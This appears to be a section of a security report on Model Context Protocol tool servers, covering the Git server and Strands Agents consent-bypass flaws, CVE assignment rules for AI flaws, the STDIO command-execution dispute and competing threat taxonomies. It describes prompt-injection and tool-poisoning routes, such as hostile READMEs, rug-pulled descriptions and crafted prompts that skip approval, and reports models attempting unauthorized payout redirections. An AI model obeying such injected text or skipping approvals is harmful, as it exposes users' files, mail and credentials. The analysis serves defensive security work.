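The Git server case combines a dangerous set of tools with real bugs. Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` lets an agent use Git, and an option at start-up is supposed to limit it to one repository. In January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in it:

- CVE-2025-68145: the server never compared the repository named in later calls with the one the user had configured, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*.
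- CVE-2025-68143: the `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, accepted any location that the server process could reach.
- CVE-2025-68144: two tools passed their arguments to Git unchecked. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) explains that Git could read such an argument as an option and overwrite a file.

A hostile README file could lead the model to supply the harmful arguments. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker could use the server by itself to delete files or load files from elsewhere on the disk into the model's context. The server offered no direct way to send those files out.

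The flaws became much more serious when the agent could also write files, through Anthropic's filesystem server or the code editor's own functions. Git can run commands named in a repository's configuration. The Git server could create a repository in the wrong place, but an attacker also needed a way to write its configuration. The filesystem server could write that file but could not run commands. With both servers, the agent could create the repository, write the configuration and then trigger the command through a routine Git operation.

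The filesystem server wrote only where it had permission to write, and the host had permission to load both servers. Only the Git server exceeded its limits, because it lacked checks to keep it inside the user's repository. This is privilege escalation because the attacker gained access that nobody had granted. He et al. treat the Git server as a clear example of missing input validation.

Cyata told The Register that each server "might look safe in isolation", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. The Git server was not safe in isolation, since it could destroy files on its own. But the combination of servers seems to have affected how people judged the flaws. Anthropic marked Cyata's first report, which covered the unchecked paths, as "informative" within a day. It reopened the report after a second one demonstrated code execution,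 and accepted the findings in September 2025.

The CVE record for `git_init`, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), rates the flaw's impact as none on the server itself and high on other systems. These ratings fit an attack that does its worst damage outside the faulty program.

By December 2025, Anthropic had removed `git_init` and added the missing checks. Cyata still advises users to review which servers run together. If the filesystem server has permission to write inside the Git server's one allowed repository, it can presumably still change that repository's configuration, and no path check in the Git server would prevent that.

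### The consent bypass in Strands Agents Tools

Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents, comes with a package of ready-made tools. These run inside the agent's own program instead of on a separate tool server, but the model calls them in the same way. One of them, `python_repl`, asks the operator for approval before running Python code. Another, `batch`, runs several tools in a single call.

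The `non_interactive_mode` setting turns off the approval step, which is useful when an agent runs unattended. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) describes how a crafted prompt could make the model pass this setting to `python_repl` through `batch`, which let the code run without approval. Amazon scored the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-78379 Detail* (2026).

The model had permission to call both tools, `batch` had permission to pass arguments to other tools, and `python_repl` had permission to skip the approval step if the operator chose that. The flaw was that any caller of `python_repl` could make the operator's choice. The model could run code with approval but had no permission to waive it, so this too is escalation.

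The bypass worked only if the same agent had both tools, and AWS told users who could not yet update to remove one of them. The fixed `python_repl` reads the setting only from an environment variable, which the operator controls.

Amazon had disclosed three similar flaws in the same package during the preceding four weeks. In AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), the model could directly turn off the approval step for a tool that runs system commands. In AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), the operator could restrict a credential to approved hosts, but the model could choose the proxy that carried the request. In AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), memory tools separated customers only by a namespace, which the model could supply.

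In all four cases, the developers let a security decision depend on a value that the model could control. Reviewers can look for this mistake in any tool's schema. The `batch` route is harder to spot because reviewers can find it only by checking what one tool can pass to another.

### A tool that audits servers for excessive permissions

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents `mcp-sec-audit`, a program released in March 2026 that checks servers before anyone installs them. The same team compared seven clients' defences against poisoned descriptions. The program's results on a tool-poisoning benchmark cover nine categories. Six are things a server can do: read files, write files, run commands, read environment variables, open outgoing network connections and accept incoming ones. The other three are signs of an attack, which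 are injected instructions, overridden parameters and interference with the order of tool calls.

The program's static method searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and text patterns. Its dynamic method runs the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs and records which files, commands and connections it uses. The program then adds up the weighted findings to get a risk score and suggests general precautions, such as giving the server read-only access to a folder.

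| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 491 samples from the MCPTox benchmark | Flagged 367 (74.7%) |
| Two deliberately vulnerable Python servers, static method | Flagged both |
| Seven deliberately vulnerable JavaScript servers, static method | Flagged none |
| All nine vulnerable servers, dynamic method | Flagged all nine |

Huang and colleagues also report a detection rate of 100% on MCPTox, but only for samples that contain the indicators the program searches for, which is close to circular. The program rated 92.3% of the results low risk, although the benchmark is meant to represent attacks. The static method failed on the JavaScript servers because it cannot yet analyse that language.

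The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although one had outdated packages, another imitated a trusted name and others contained injected text. The score may therefore reflect something these servers share, such as how they start up. The researchers tested no harmless servers in this experiment, so they could not measure the false alarm rate, and a program that flagged every server would also have caught all nine.

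A larger problem is that the program detects what a server can do, but whether this is excessive depends on the server's job. In one of the paper's scenarios, a server built to read financial reports receives a high-risk flag for reading files, and an administrator still has to decide whether it needs that access. The program also examines one server at a time, so it could flag the Git server and the filesystem server separately without identifying the danger of running them together.

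### Whether correct parts can make a vulnerable whole

A developer might argue that nothing is vulnerable if every part follows its specification. The GitHub attack is the best evidence for this view, because the stranger, the server and the host all acted within the rules and no line of code was faulty. The Git server and Strands cases don't support it, because in both a component failed to enforce a limit.

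Hardy's compiler is a good reason to reject the argument. Its code was correct, and the operators caused the loss by granting it more access than the task required. The compiler needed to write to one statistics file, but its licence covered a whole directory. Similarly, the GitHub agent needed access to one public repository, but its token also covered the private ones.

One way to find the fault is to narrow the permissions or separate the tools without changing any component. If the harm becomes impossible and the user's task still works, the fault was in the default grant or the combination. A token limited to the public repository would have passed this test, because the agent could still have read the open issues. For the file leak, keeping `fetch_page` and `read_file` in separate sessions would pass if no task needed both.

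The condition that the task still works is essential, since any agent is safe if it can do nothing. The harder case is a task that needs all the tools the agent has. To forward the plumber's invoice, the mail assistant has to read strangers' mail, reach private messages and send something out, so no smaller set of tools would do. The fault can then only be that a call was allowed to run without a check on whether this particular recipient was acceptable.

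Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined this default in LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a fixed policy before running it. In his demonstration, LangChain carried out a model's request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. His checking program, ScopeGate, blocked the same request because the account was not on a list that the operator had written and the model could not change.

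ScopeGate blocked all 48 disguised requests and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that adjusted its attack after each refusal. These were small tests run by ScopeGate's own developer, and they cover values that an operator can list in advance. A list of approved repositories might not have stopped the GitHub leak, because the data went out as free text to the user's own public repository.

Better models reduce the need for such checks but do not remove it. In Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models. He describes the three products' defaults as design choices that leave the check to whoever builds the application, and does not claim that the products deserve a CVE identifier.

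Someone is still responsible under that division of labour. The framework's developer chose a default that runs calls unchecked, and the application's developer chose to rely on it. When a user connects two servers from different makers, neither maker chose the combination, and the person who configured the host may be the only one who can undo it.

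## When a flaw counts as a vulnerability

Scanners and administrators find known flaws largely by CVE identifier, so a flaw without one is easy to overlook. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides whether a flaw gets an identifier, and all CNAs must follow the same CVE Program rules. These rules are easy to apply to faulty code but harder to apply to poisoned descriptions, changed tools and risky combinations.

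### The conditions for an identifier

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also describes a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

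A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if no code is faulty. If a host's stated policy is to ask before it sends mail, an attack that uses a poisoned tool description to skip that step violates the policy. CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* treats a weakness as insecure behaviour from any source, including design, configuration or a model's data, though it notes that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. The rules do require every CVE record to name at least one product, which is difficult when the harm comes from several programs together.

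A CNA should assign an identifier, even if no fix exists, when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and someone has disclosed the flaw or will probably do so. It must not base this decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services. If it cannot decide after a fair effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the issue under one name.

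Several rules bear directly on tool servers.

| Situation | What the CNA does |
|---|---|
| General-purpose code that is malicious on purpose | Must not call it a vulnerability |
| A product that someone modified to make it malicious | May call it a vulnerability |
| An insecure default setting | Should call it a vulnerability, but may decline if the default is well documented and widely known |
| A well-understood change from the default by an authorised user | Should not call it a vulnerability |
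| A way around a detection method that is imperfect by nature | Should not call it a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw |
| A flaw that arises from using another product's functions or specification | Must give each vulnerable implementation its own identifier if a secure way to use them exists, or assign one identifier in total if none does |

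The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE ID. If a supplier concludes that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no rule makes them accept a supplier's denial. If the first CNA declines and the flaw is already public, a Root (an organisation that supervises other CNAs) has to make its own determination. If the flaw is still secret, the person who reported it has to open a dispute.

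Researchers often cannot tell in advance what a vendor will accept as a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks in theirs.

### Guidance on AI flaws

The CVE Program formed an AI working group in August 2024. The group's survey on when a flaw in an AI system should get an identifier had "surprisingly mixed" results, according to meeting notes (CVE Program, 2025). The group's guidance, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, went online on 18 February 2025. Notes published the next day describe an effort to collect comments from CNAs and other AI groups (CVE Program, 2025).

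Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, written for the security company Zafran, describes the group's early conclusions on prompt injection. Injection that only gets past a detector generally does not qualify, but injection that leads to a classic security failure, such as exposure of personal data, can. The August 2026 rules make a similar distinction in their clause on imperfect detection.

A flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting product, counted as a vulnerability because an attacker could use prompt injection to copy out the contents of a private issue. The record for CVE-2024-3303, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the affected GitLab versions. The model was following text as models do, but the application let a stranger's text reach private data.

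In October 2025 the working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. It covered problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in the models, and Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

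NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues from the purpose of a CVE identifier, which is to help people find and fix a particular flaw. Attacks such as extracting training data or forcing wrong answers exploit normal behaviour that all models share, so an identifier for one model would only repeat that models are open to such attacks. The fix, such as access control or output filtering, belongs in the surrounding software. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes on unchecked queries.

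For doubtful cases, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has backdoored through their training data, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track.

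The premise that models share these weaknesses is only partly true of tool poisoning, since Shaikh and Montaruli found that attack success rates differ widely between models. But a CVE record marks a version as affected or unaffected, and a success rate does not determine which label applies. The argument is stronger for remedies, since an application can require approval for a payment whichever model it uses.

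In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of language-model agents to measure how AI flaws appear in about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Some agents classify each record and others criticise the result.

| Category | Share of all records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to AI | 1.57% | 2,000 |
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
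| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |

About a third of the AI records concerned adversarial attacks, so CNAs do assign identifiers to such flaws. Maugeri found that they have done so more since 2024. The smallest category is also the most sensitive to misclassification. If the agents wrongly put 0.1% of all records there, about 130 of its 670 records would be errors. Maugeri recommends adding full advisories to the input and using more advanced models. His count also excludes flaws that never received an identifier.

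### A hostile server

A calendar server built to deliver a poisoned description gets no CVE identifier, because it was malicious from the start and has no sound version for an update to restore. The rule refers to malicious code, and a description is text, but a CNA would presumably treat them alike.

If an attacker takes over an honest server and poisons its description, the CNA may, but need not, assign a CVE identifier for that server. The `postmark-mcp` package seems to fit this rule, yet Snyk's notice about it lists no CVE identifier. Because assignment is optional, similar backdoors may not all receive identifiers.

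A hostile server can also expose a flaw in the software that connects to it. The vulnerability identifier then belongs to that software, as with mcp-remote.

### A client that shows no warning

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the client was supposed to prevent. If an attacker can get around an approval step, the client has a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. Amazon, which is a CNA, assigned CVE-2026-78379 to the consent bypass in Strands Agents Tools, and GCVE lists versions before 0.8.5 as affected. The Cursor dialog that hid the argument containing a stolen key would also be a good candidate, because users could not meaningfully approve an argument that was hidden from them.

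Under the detection rule, a product with a scanner like Shaikh and Montaruli's would not get a new identifier for each wording of a poisoned description that the scanner missed. It could get one if a coding error made the scanner skip a whole field.

The hardest case is a client that neither scans tool descriptions nor warns the user. Such a client breaks no mandatory rule of the protocol, but a CNA could still decide that it violates an implicit policy, or that running tools without asking is an insecure default. The supplier usually gets to decide first, however. It can also point to its documentation, as Microsoft did for AutoGen, because a CNA may excuse a default that is well documented and widely known.

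### An unannounced change to a hosted tool

A flaw in a hosted service can have a CVE identifier, and the CVE Program has a tag for records whose products exist only as hosted services. The operator of the service may be the CNA that decides whether to assign an identifier. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes but not for server-side issues. It also excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour, which it handles through separate channels.

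Leaving out server-side issues is reasonable if the operator can fix the bug and users have nothing to do, but it works badly for a rug pull. If the operator of a remote mail server secretly copies messages for a week, customers still need to be told to check their mail or replace exposed credentials after the old version is restored. Under the CNA rules, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign an identifier when people other than the supplier need to act, which favours an identifier here. But the operator who made the change is unlikely to ask for one, and the rule on products that turn malicious permits an identifier but does not require it.

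When a tool changes without malicious intent, as with the new `copy_to` field, the host is a better candidate for a vulnerability than the server because it kept the old approval in force. A CNA could call that an insecure default. But the maintainers of the protocol's software kit have already rejected a report on changed descriptions, so such a change tends not to get a CVE identifier for either the server or the host.

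### Two sound servers

A file reader and a page fetcher that can leak a contract when used together do not get a CVE identifier. Each works as intended, and connecting them is the type of user configuration change that CNAs should not call a vulnerability. Listing both tools as affected would also make scanners flag every copy, including those that nobody has combined.

The answer changes if one part exceeds its limits. All three identifiers in the Git server case are for `mcp-server-git`, although the worst attack also needed a way to write files. The answer might also change if a host came with both tools connected and approved, because the host's developer would have chosen the combination.

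At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should capture how vulnerabilities combine. That would help with the Git server but not with two sound servers, because neither has a vulnerability to link.

### The dispute over local servers

A host starts a local (STDIO) server by running a command from its configuration, such as a program name and the file to open with it. The protocol's official software kits provide a function that runs the command with its arguments.

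In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this function a critical vulnerability at the core of the protocol. The function runs any command it receives, even one that does not start a tool server. The caller then gets an error, but the command has already run. This is dangerous wherever an outsider can influence the configuration, and OX Security found four ways for that to happen:

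- Web interfaces let visitors add their own servers. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, gave any visitor a session token without a login.
- Some products filtered commands, but the filters were incomplete. Flowise allowed only certain programs, and the researchers used one of those to start another.
- Prompt injection could change the configuration of a code editor. In Windsurf, text from a hostile website led the agent to add a server, and the editor ran its command without asking.
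- Public directories accepted malicious listings. Nine of the eleven that the researchers tried took their test entry.

The researchers also ran commands on six live commercial services. Their estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is less certain, because a program can contain the function without letting a stranger choose the command.

More than 30 disclosures produced ten listed cases, each against a product that used the function.

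| Product | How the attacker sets the command | Identifier | Status in OX Security's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Web interface | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported |
| LiteLLM | Configuration, after login | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
| Agent Zero | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported |
| Fay Framework | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported |
| Bisheng | Web interface, with open registration | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
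| Langchain-Chatchat | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported |
| Jaaz | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-33224 | Reported |
| Upsonic | Arguments to an allowed program | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning |
| Windsurf | Prompt injection | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |
| DocsGPT | Altered connection type | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |

Bisheng and Jaaz have the same CVE identifier in the list. The CVE Program allows this only when the vulnerability is the same, so one entry is probably a misprint unless both products contain the same faulty code. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports at least 14 identifiers, but none for the protocol itself.

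OX Security's argument that the official kits are at fault has four premises.

1. The kits run whatever command they receive. Nobody disputes this.
2. Many applications let outsiders influence the command. The ten products are good evidence.
3. Application developers cannot be expected to notice the danger. "Developers are not security engineers," the researchers told ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. The number of products with the same mistake supports them, as does the lack of any warning in the kits, although Flowise's developers did see the risk.
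4. One change in the kits would protect everyone. This is the weakest premise. OX Security suggested that developers define a fixed list of commands for users to choose from, or set a parameter that explicitly allows arbitrary ones. The Flowise case shows that a list of program names is not enough, because the arguments also matter. A developer who commented on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* added that an attacker who publishes a malicious server can simply put the harmful code in the server.

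Anthropic and others who defend the kits also rely on four premises.

1. Starting a program is the purpose of the function. This is true, and Cantina, a security company, points out that the protocol's own guidance treats local server setup as a code-execution risk that calls for consent, transparency and sandboxing.
2. The user approves the command. Anthropic told OX Security that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That describes an editor that asks before changing its configuration. It does not describe Windsurf, or LangFlow, where the attacker fills in a form on someone else's server.
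3. A general standard has to stay flexible, so the kits cannot decide which commands are acceptable. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. This is a good reason not to ban commands, but it does not rule out a parameter that makes developers opt in to arbitrary ones.
4. Whoever builds the application must therefore check the input. OX Security's own examples support this, because they contrast a safe call, with the command written into the code, with an unsafe one that takes it from the user.

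That contrast largely decides whether the protocol gets a single identifier or each implementation gets its own. When a secure way to use another product's function exists, the rules give each vulnerable implementation its own identifier, and the CNAs assigned them that way. A single identifier for the protocol would require showing that no secure use is possible. OX Security could instead argue that the kits have an insecure default, since few developers would expect the command to run even when the server fails to launch. But the kits have no default command, because the application always supplies it.

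Anthropic later changed its security policy. ITPro reports that Anthropic now advises caution with STDIO adapters in particular and makes developers responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol project's security page now lists attacks between a client and its local server among intentional behaviours that are not vulnerabilities. That exclusion does not quite cover OX Security's cases, where an outsider chooses the command. Still, clearer documentation makes it harder to claim that the behaviour is a surprising default.

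The rule on implementations does not determine whether the kits are well designed. An opt-in parameter would make the risky choice visible to anyone reviewing the code, though it would not stop a careless developer. Without a change in the kits, researchers have to find and report each vulnerable application separately, and scanners have no identifier to match for applications that nobody has examined.

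### AI developers as numbering authorities

Organisations that specialise in AI now make more of these decisions. On 29 April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced that its CSAI Foundation had become a CNA. *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026) describes the foundation as the first CNA whose scope explicitly includes MCP servers. Researchers can go to it when a small server's maintainer has no CNA.

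Callahan reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic could therefore be the first to decide whether a flaw in its own host applications counts as a vulnerability. Responsibility for the protocol's software development kits is less clear. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Anthropic still maintained them although the protocol belonged to the Linux Foundation, but according to the project's security page, CVE requests go through GitHub's CNA. If both scopes cover a flaw and the two CNAs disagree, an organisation above them decides.

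The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* gives AI companies a different role, which concerns flaws that their models find in other people's software, whether or not that software uses AI. The pilot runs for six months before a formal review. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has called for AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

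Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and check for duplicates. They may not assign identifiers for products whose suppliers are CNAs. Other suppliers can choose a CNA themselves, and the AI company may assign an identifier only if none has done so after 72 hours. These limits address complaints that people who handle reports made at the July forum about false positives, duplicates and findings with no obvious owner. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

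Under one criterion stricter than the general rules, a participant should not assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. This could exclude tool server flaws that matter. For example, OX Security describes LangFlow as designed for local deployment, but found more than 915 copies open to the internet. If the developers declared public installations unsupported, the criterion would count against assigning an identifier, even though hundreds of operators would still need the warning.

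## Threat taxonomies for tool servers

A threat taxonomy names types of threat, whereas a CVE identifier refers to one flaw in one product. Taxonomies help most with attacks that never receive a CVE identifier. Six taxonomies now cover tool servers, and MITRE has added tool attacks to its general catalogue of attacks on AI. These taxonomies often give the same incident different labels.

### What the lists sort

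The operator of a mail server could rewrite the description of `send_message` after users have approved it, so that it instructs the model to add a stranger's address to the recipient field of every message. In this example, the host does not warn users about the change. How a taxonomy classifies this threat depends on what the taxonomy sorts.

| Sorted by | Label for the mail case | Another case with the same label |
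|---|---|---|
| Attack | Rug pull | An operator adds secret copying to the server's code |
| Attacker | Hostile operator | A server is malicious from its first release |
| Risk | Leak of private mail | A stranger's email makes the agent forward messages |
| Stage | Update | Someone hijacks a package and publishes a new version |
| Cause | No check that the text is still the approved one | A new owner takes over the server's domain |

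Lists built on different principles don't match one to one, because two cases can share a label under one principle and have different labels under another. For example, secret copying in the server's code is a rug pull like the mail case, but its cause is different because the tool's text never changes. *MCP-38* tries to match its 38 threats to the categories of a shorter list, and ten of them fall under "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities". These ten include both rug pulls and an attacker reading a server's tool list to learn what it can do, so the shorter list's label isn't enough to identify the threat.

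### How their makers built them

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of the ten main web application risks, maintains two of the six lists. OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts. This list covers AI agents in general, not only tool servers. A post from OWASP (2025) links its categories to incidents, such as "rogue agents" to an incident at the coding company Replit.

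The MCP Top 10, also from OWASP, covers the protocol itself. Its categories are exposed credentials, permissions that grow over time, tool poisoning, supply chain attacks, command injection, prompt injection, weak authentication, missing logs, unapproved servers and context shared too widely. The list is in beta and the project is in the third of five planned phases, so the categories may still change.

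*MCP-38*, released as version 1.0 in March 2026, divides the protocol into four parts (the user's approvals, the client, the messages and the server) and identifies what an attacker could control, forge or exhaust in each. It compares these candidate threats with existing frameworks, merges those with the same root cause, and then drops any without evidence from a CVE record, an advisory, a researcher's demonstration or a server directory. It sorts the remaining 38 into five groups by the type of countermeasure each one needs.

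This procedure is unusually explicit, but the result doesn't fully follow it. Under its rules, a threat that an existing framework fully describes should not get a new identifier, yet command injection, path traversal and direct prompt injection all got new ones.

SAFE-MCP takes its format from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour in ordinary computer networks that gives each technique an identifier. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), which hosts the project, reports more than 80 techniques, including SAFE-T1201, the "MCP Rugpull Attack". A security team can use the identifiers to check whether its set-up stops each technique. An early *SAFE-MCP Community Recap* (2025) describes every entry as based on a real attack, and its examples include npm packages that stole login keys.

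The governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI approved its list on 8 January 2026, although the document is still labeled "Draft". The list has 34 numbered threats in 12 categories. Most categories name a missing or failed control, such as "Missing Integrity/Verification Controls". The Coalition also divides the threats into three tiers: 7 specific to MCP, 8 known threats that take a different form in MCP, and 19 conventional threats.

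*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, December 2025) derives its taxonomy from earlier research. For each of eight security categories, it gives the impact, the phase in which the threat occurs (installation, update or execution) and the supporting studies. Four more categories cover safety, which the paper defines as harm without a security breach. Six of the eight security categories cite the same study, by Guo and colleagues, and one relies on it alone, so the taxonomy partly reflects what one team chose to test.

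A list can also rank threats by score. SecurityWeek's *Top 25 MCP Vulnerabilities Reveal How AI Agents Can Be Exploited* describes a ranking by the security company Adversa, which weights impact at 40%, ease of exploitation at 30%, prevalence at 20% and difficulty of repair at 10%. Prompt injection comes first. Preference manipulation comes 24th, partly because Adversa rates it "very complex" to exploit, a level meant for attacks that are theoretical or need a state's resources. That rating looks wrong, since Faghih and colleagues made GPT-4.1 favour a tool by adding one sentence to the tool's description.

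### Attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) applies the ATT&CK format to attacks on AI systems, organizing them by tactic and technique. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing data, and a technique is a way to achieve it. MITRE bases the entries on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams. MITRE and the security company Zenity developed a first group of 14 entries focused on agents.

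The July 2026 release contains the techniques below, along with broader ones for making an agent call a tool (AML.T0053) and for stealing data through such a call (AML.T0086). The last column gives MITRE's rating of the evidence. "Realized" means attackers have used the technique in a real incident, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "feasible" means it has worked in research.

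| Identifier | Technique | What the attacker does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0115.002 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools | Offers a harmful tool in a registry or as a remote service | Realized |
| AML.T0010.005 | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool | Gets into the victim's system through a tool | Realized |
| AML.T0109 | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Wins users with an honest version, then sends a harmful update | Realized |
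| AML.T0011.002 | User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Relies on the victim to invoke the tool | Realized |
| AML.T0110.000 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions | Puts hostile text in a description or schema | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0110.001 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation | Hides harmful behaviour in the tool's code | Realized |
| AML.T0110.002 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response | Makes the tool return hostile text | Feasible |
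| AML.T0099 | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Plants hostile text in data that an honest tool retrieves | Feasible |
| AML.T0098 | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses an agent's tools to search for passwords and keys | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0101 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses an agent's tools to destroy data | Realized |

MITRE uses "tool poisoning" for harmful code and tool results as well as hostile descriptions. For example, its entry for the implementation technique lists the postmark-mcp backdoor, which changed only the tool's behaviour.

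The "feasible" rating for data poisoning may be too low, since Invariant Labs' attack through a GitHub issue looks like a realistic demonstration of the technique.

### The mail case in each scheme

The mail case has three parts that a scheme might classify: the change after approval, the hostile text and the leaked mail.

| Scheme | Change after approval | Hostile text | Leaked mail |
|---|---|---|---|
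| OWASP MCP Top 10 | No category of its own; MCP04, supply chain attacks, is closest | MCP03, Tool Poisoning | No clear category |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | ASI04 again | ASI02, Tool Misuse & Exploitation |
| *MCP-38* | MCP-16, Rug Pull, and MCP-27, Missing Integrity Verification | MCP-10, Tool Description Poisoning | MCP-24, Data Exfiltration via Tool Output |
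| Coalition for Secure AI | Threat 32, Dependency/Update Attack | Threat 2, Tool Poisoning | Threat 24, Data Exfiltration & Corruption |
| Gaire and colleagues | Supply-Chain & Model-Switch Attacks | Context Poisoning | Data Leakage & Privacy Risks |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0109, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | AML.T0110.000, Definition and Instructions | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

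SAFE-MCP lists the change after approval as SAFE-T1201. The labels from the agentic list follow the mapping in *MCP-38*, but another reader could reasonably choose ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, for the hostile text.

The MCP Top 10 fits the case least well. "Tool Poisoning" is an accurate label for the text, but users can't tell from it that a tool they reviewed last month may have changed since. The entry on permissions that grow over time doesn't cover this change either, because the mail tool gained no new permission.

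*MCP-38* lists the change twice, once as an attack (the rug pull) and once as the missing check that allowed it. With the other two labels, the incident falls under four of its threats, in three of its five groups. Anyone using the list to count incidents would have to decide which label to keep.

The Coalition for Secure AI puts the rug pull in two categories. It is an example under missing integrity controls, where it belongs, and part of the definition of threat 32, which the Coalition's table puts under network isolation failures. The second placement looks like a mistake, because isolating the server's network would not stop its operator from rewriting a tool's description. Nine of the Coalition's 34 threats appear under more than one category.

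Assigning several ATLAS identifiers to one incident is less of a problem, because ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps. The rug pull delivers the hostile text, the text steers the model, and a tool call sends the mail out. But some techniques describe nearly the same act from different sides. Someone published the mail server as a tool (AML.T0115.002), it entered through the supply chain (AML.T0010.005), and the victim invoked it (AML.T0011.002), so adding all three identifiers would tell a reader little.

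### Coverage and overlap

*MCP-38* claims to be comprehensive because its threats cover all ten categories of both the agentic list and OWASP's list for language models. This is weak evidence, since categories as broad as "supply chain" are easy to cover. The paper also looks for gaps in five security products and reports that together they cover at most 18 of its 38 threats, but its table lists only ten different threats for them. Only one of the products, mcp-scan, is listed as detecting rug pulls, and it has since dropped its pinning feature.

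Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because they share sources. *MCP-38* and Gaire and colleagues both rely on Guo and colleagues. *MCP-38* also shares several threat names with the Coalition's earlier list, including "Full Schema Poisoning", "Resource Content Poisoning" and "Invisible Agent Activity". The bibliography of *MCP-38* does not include the Coalition's document, but both may have taken the names from a common source.

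Most of the lists start from an attacker, so they have no good place for accidental harm such as the mail tool's `copy_to` update. The Coalition for Secure AI's list comes closest to covering such harm with threat 32, which also covers servers that introduce new capabilities nobody has "vetted or approved". A host can also switch models and so change how the agent reads an unchanged description. The best place for that is the same list's threat "Overreliance on the LLM", which mentions replacing a model with a weaker one.

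Gaire and colleagues devote half of their taxonomy to harm without an attacker, but they also put hidden instructions in external data there, under "Adversarial Resilience". Prompt injection therefore appears in both halves.

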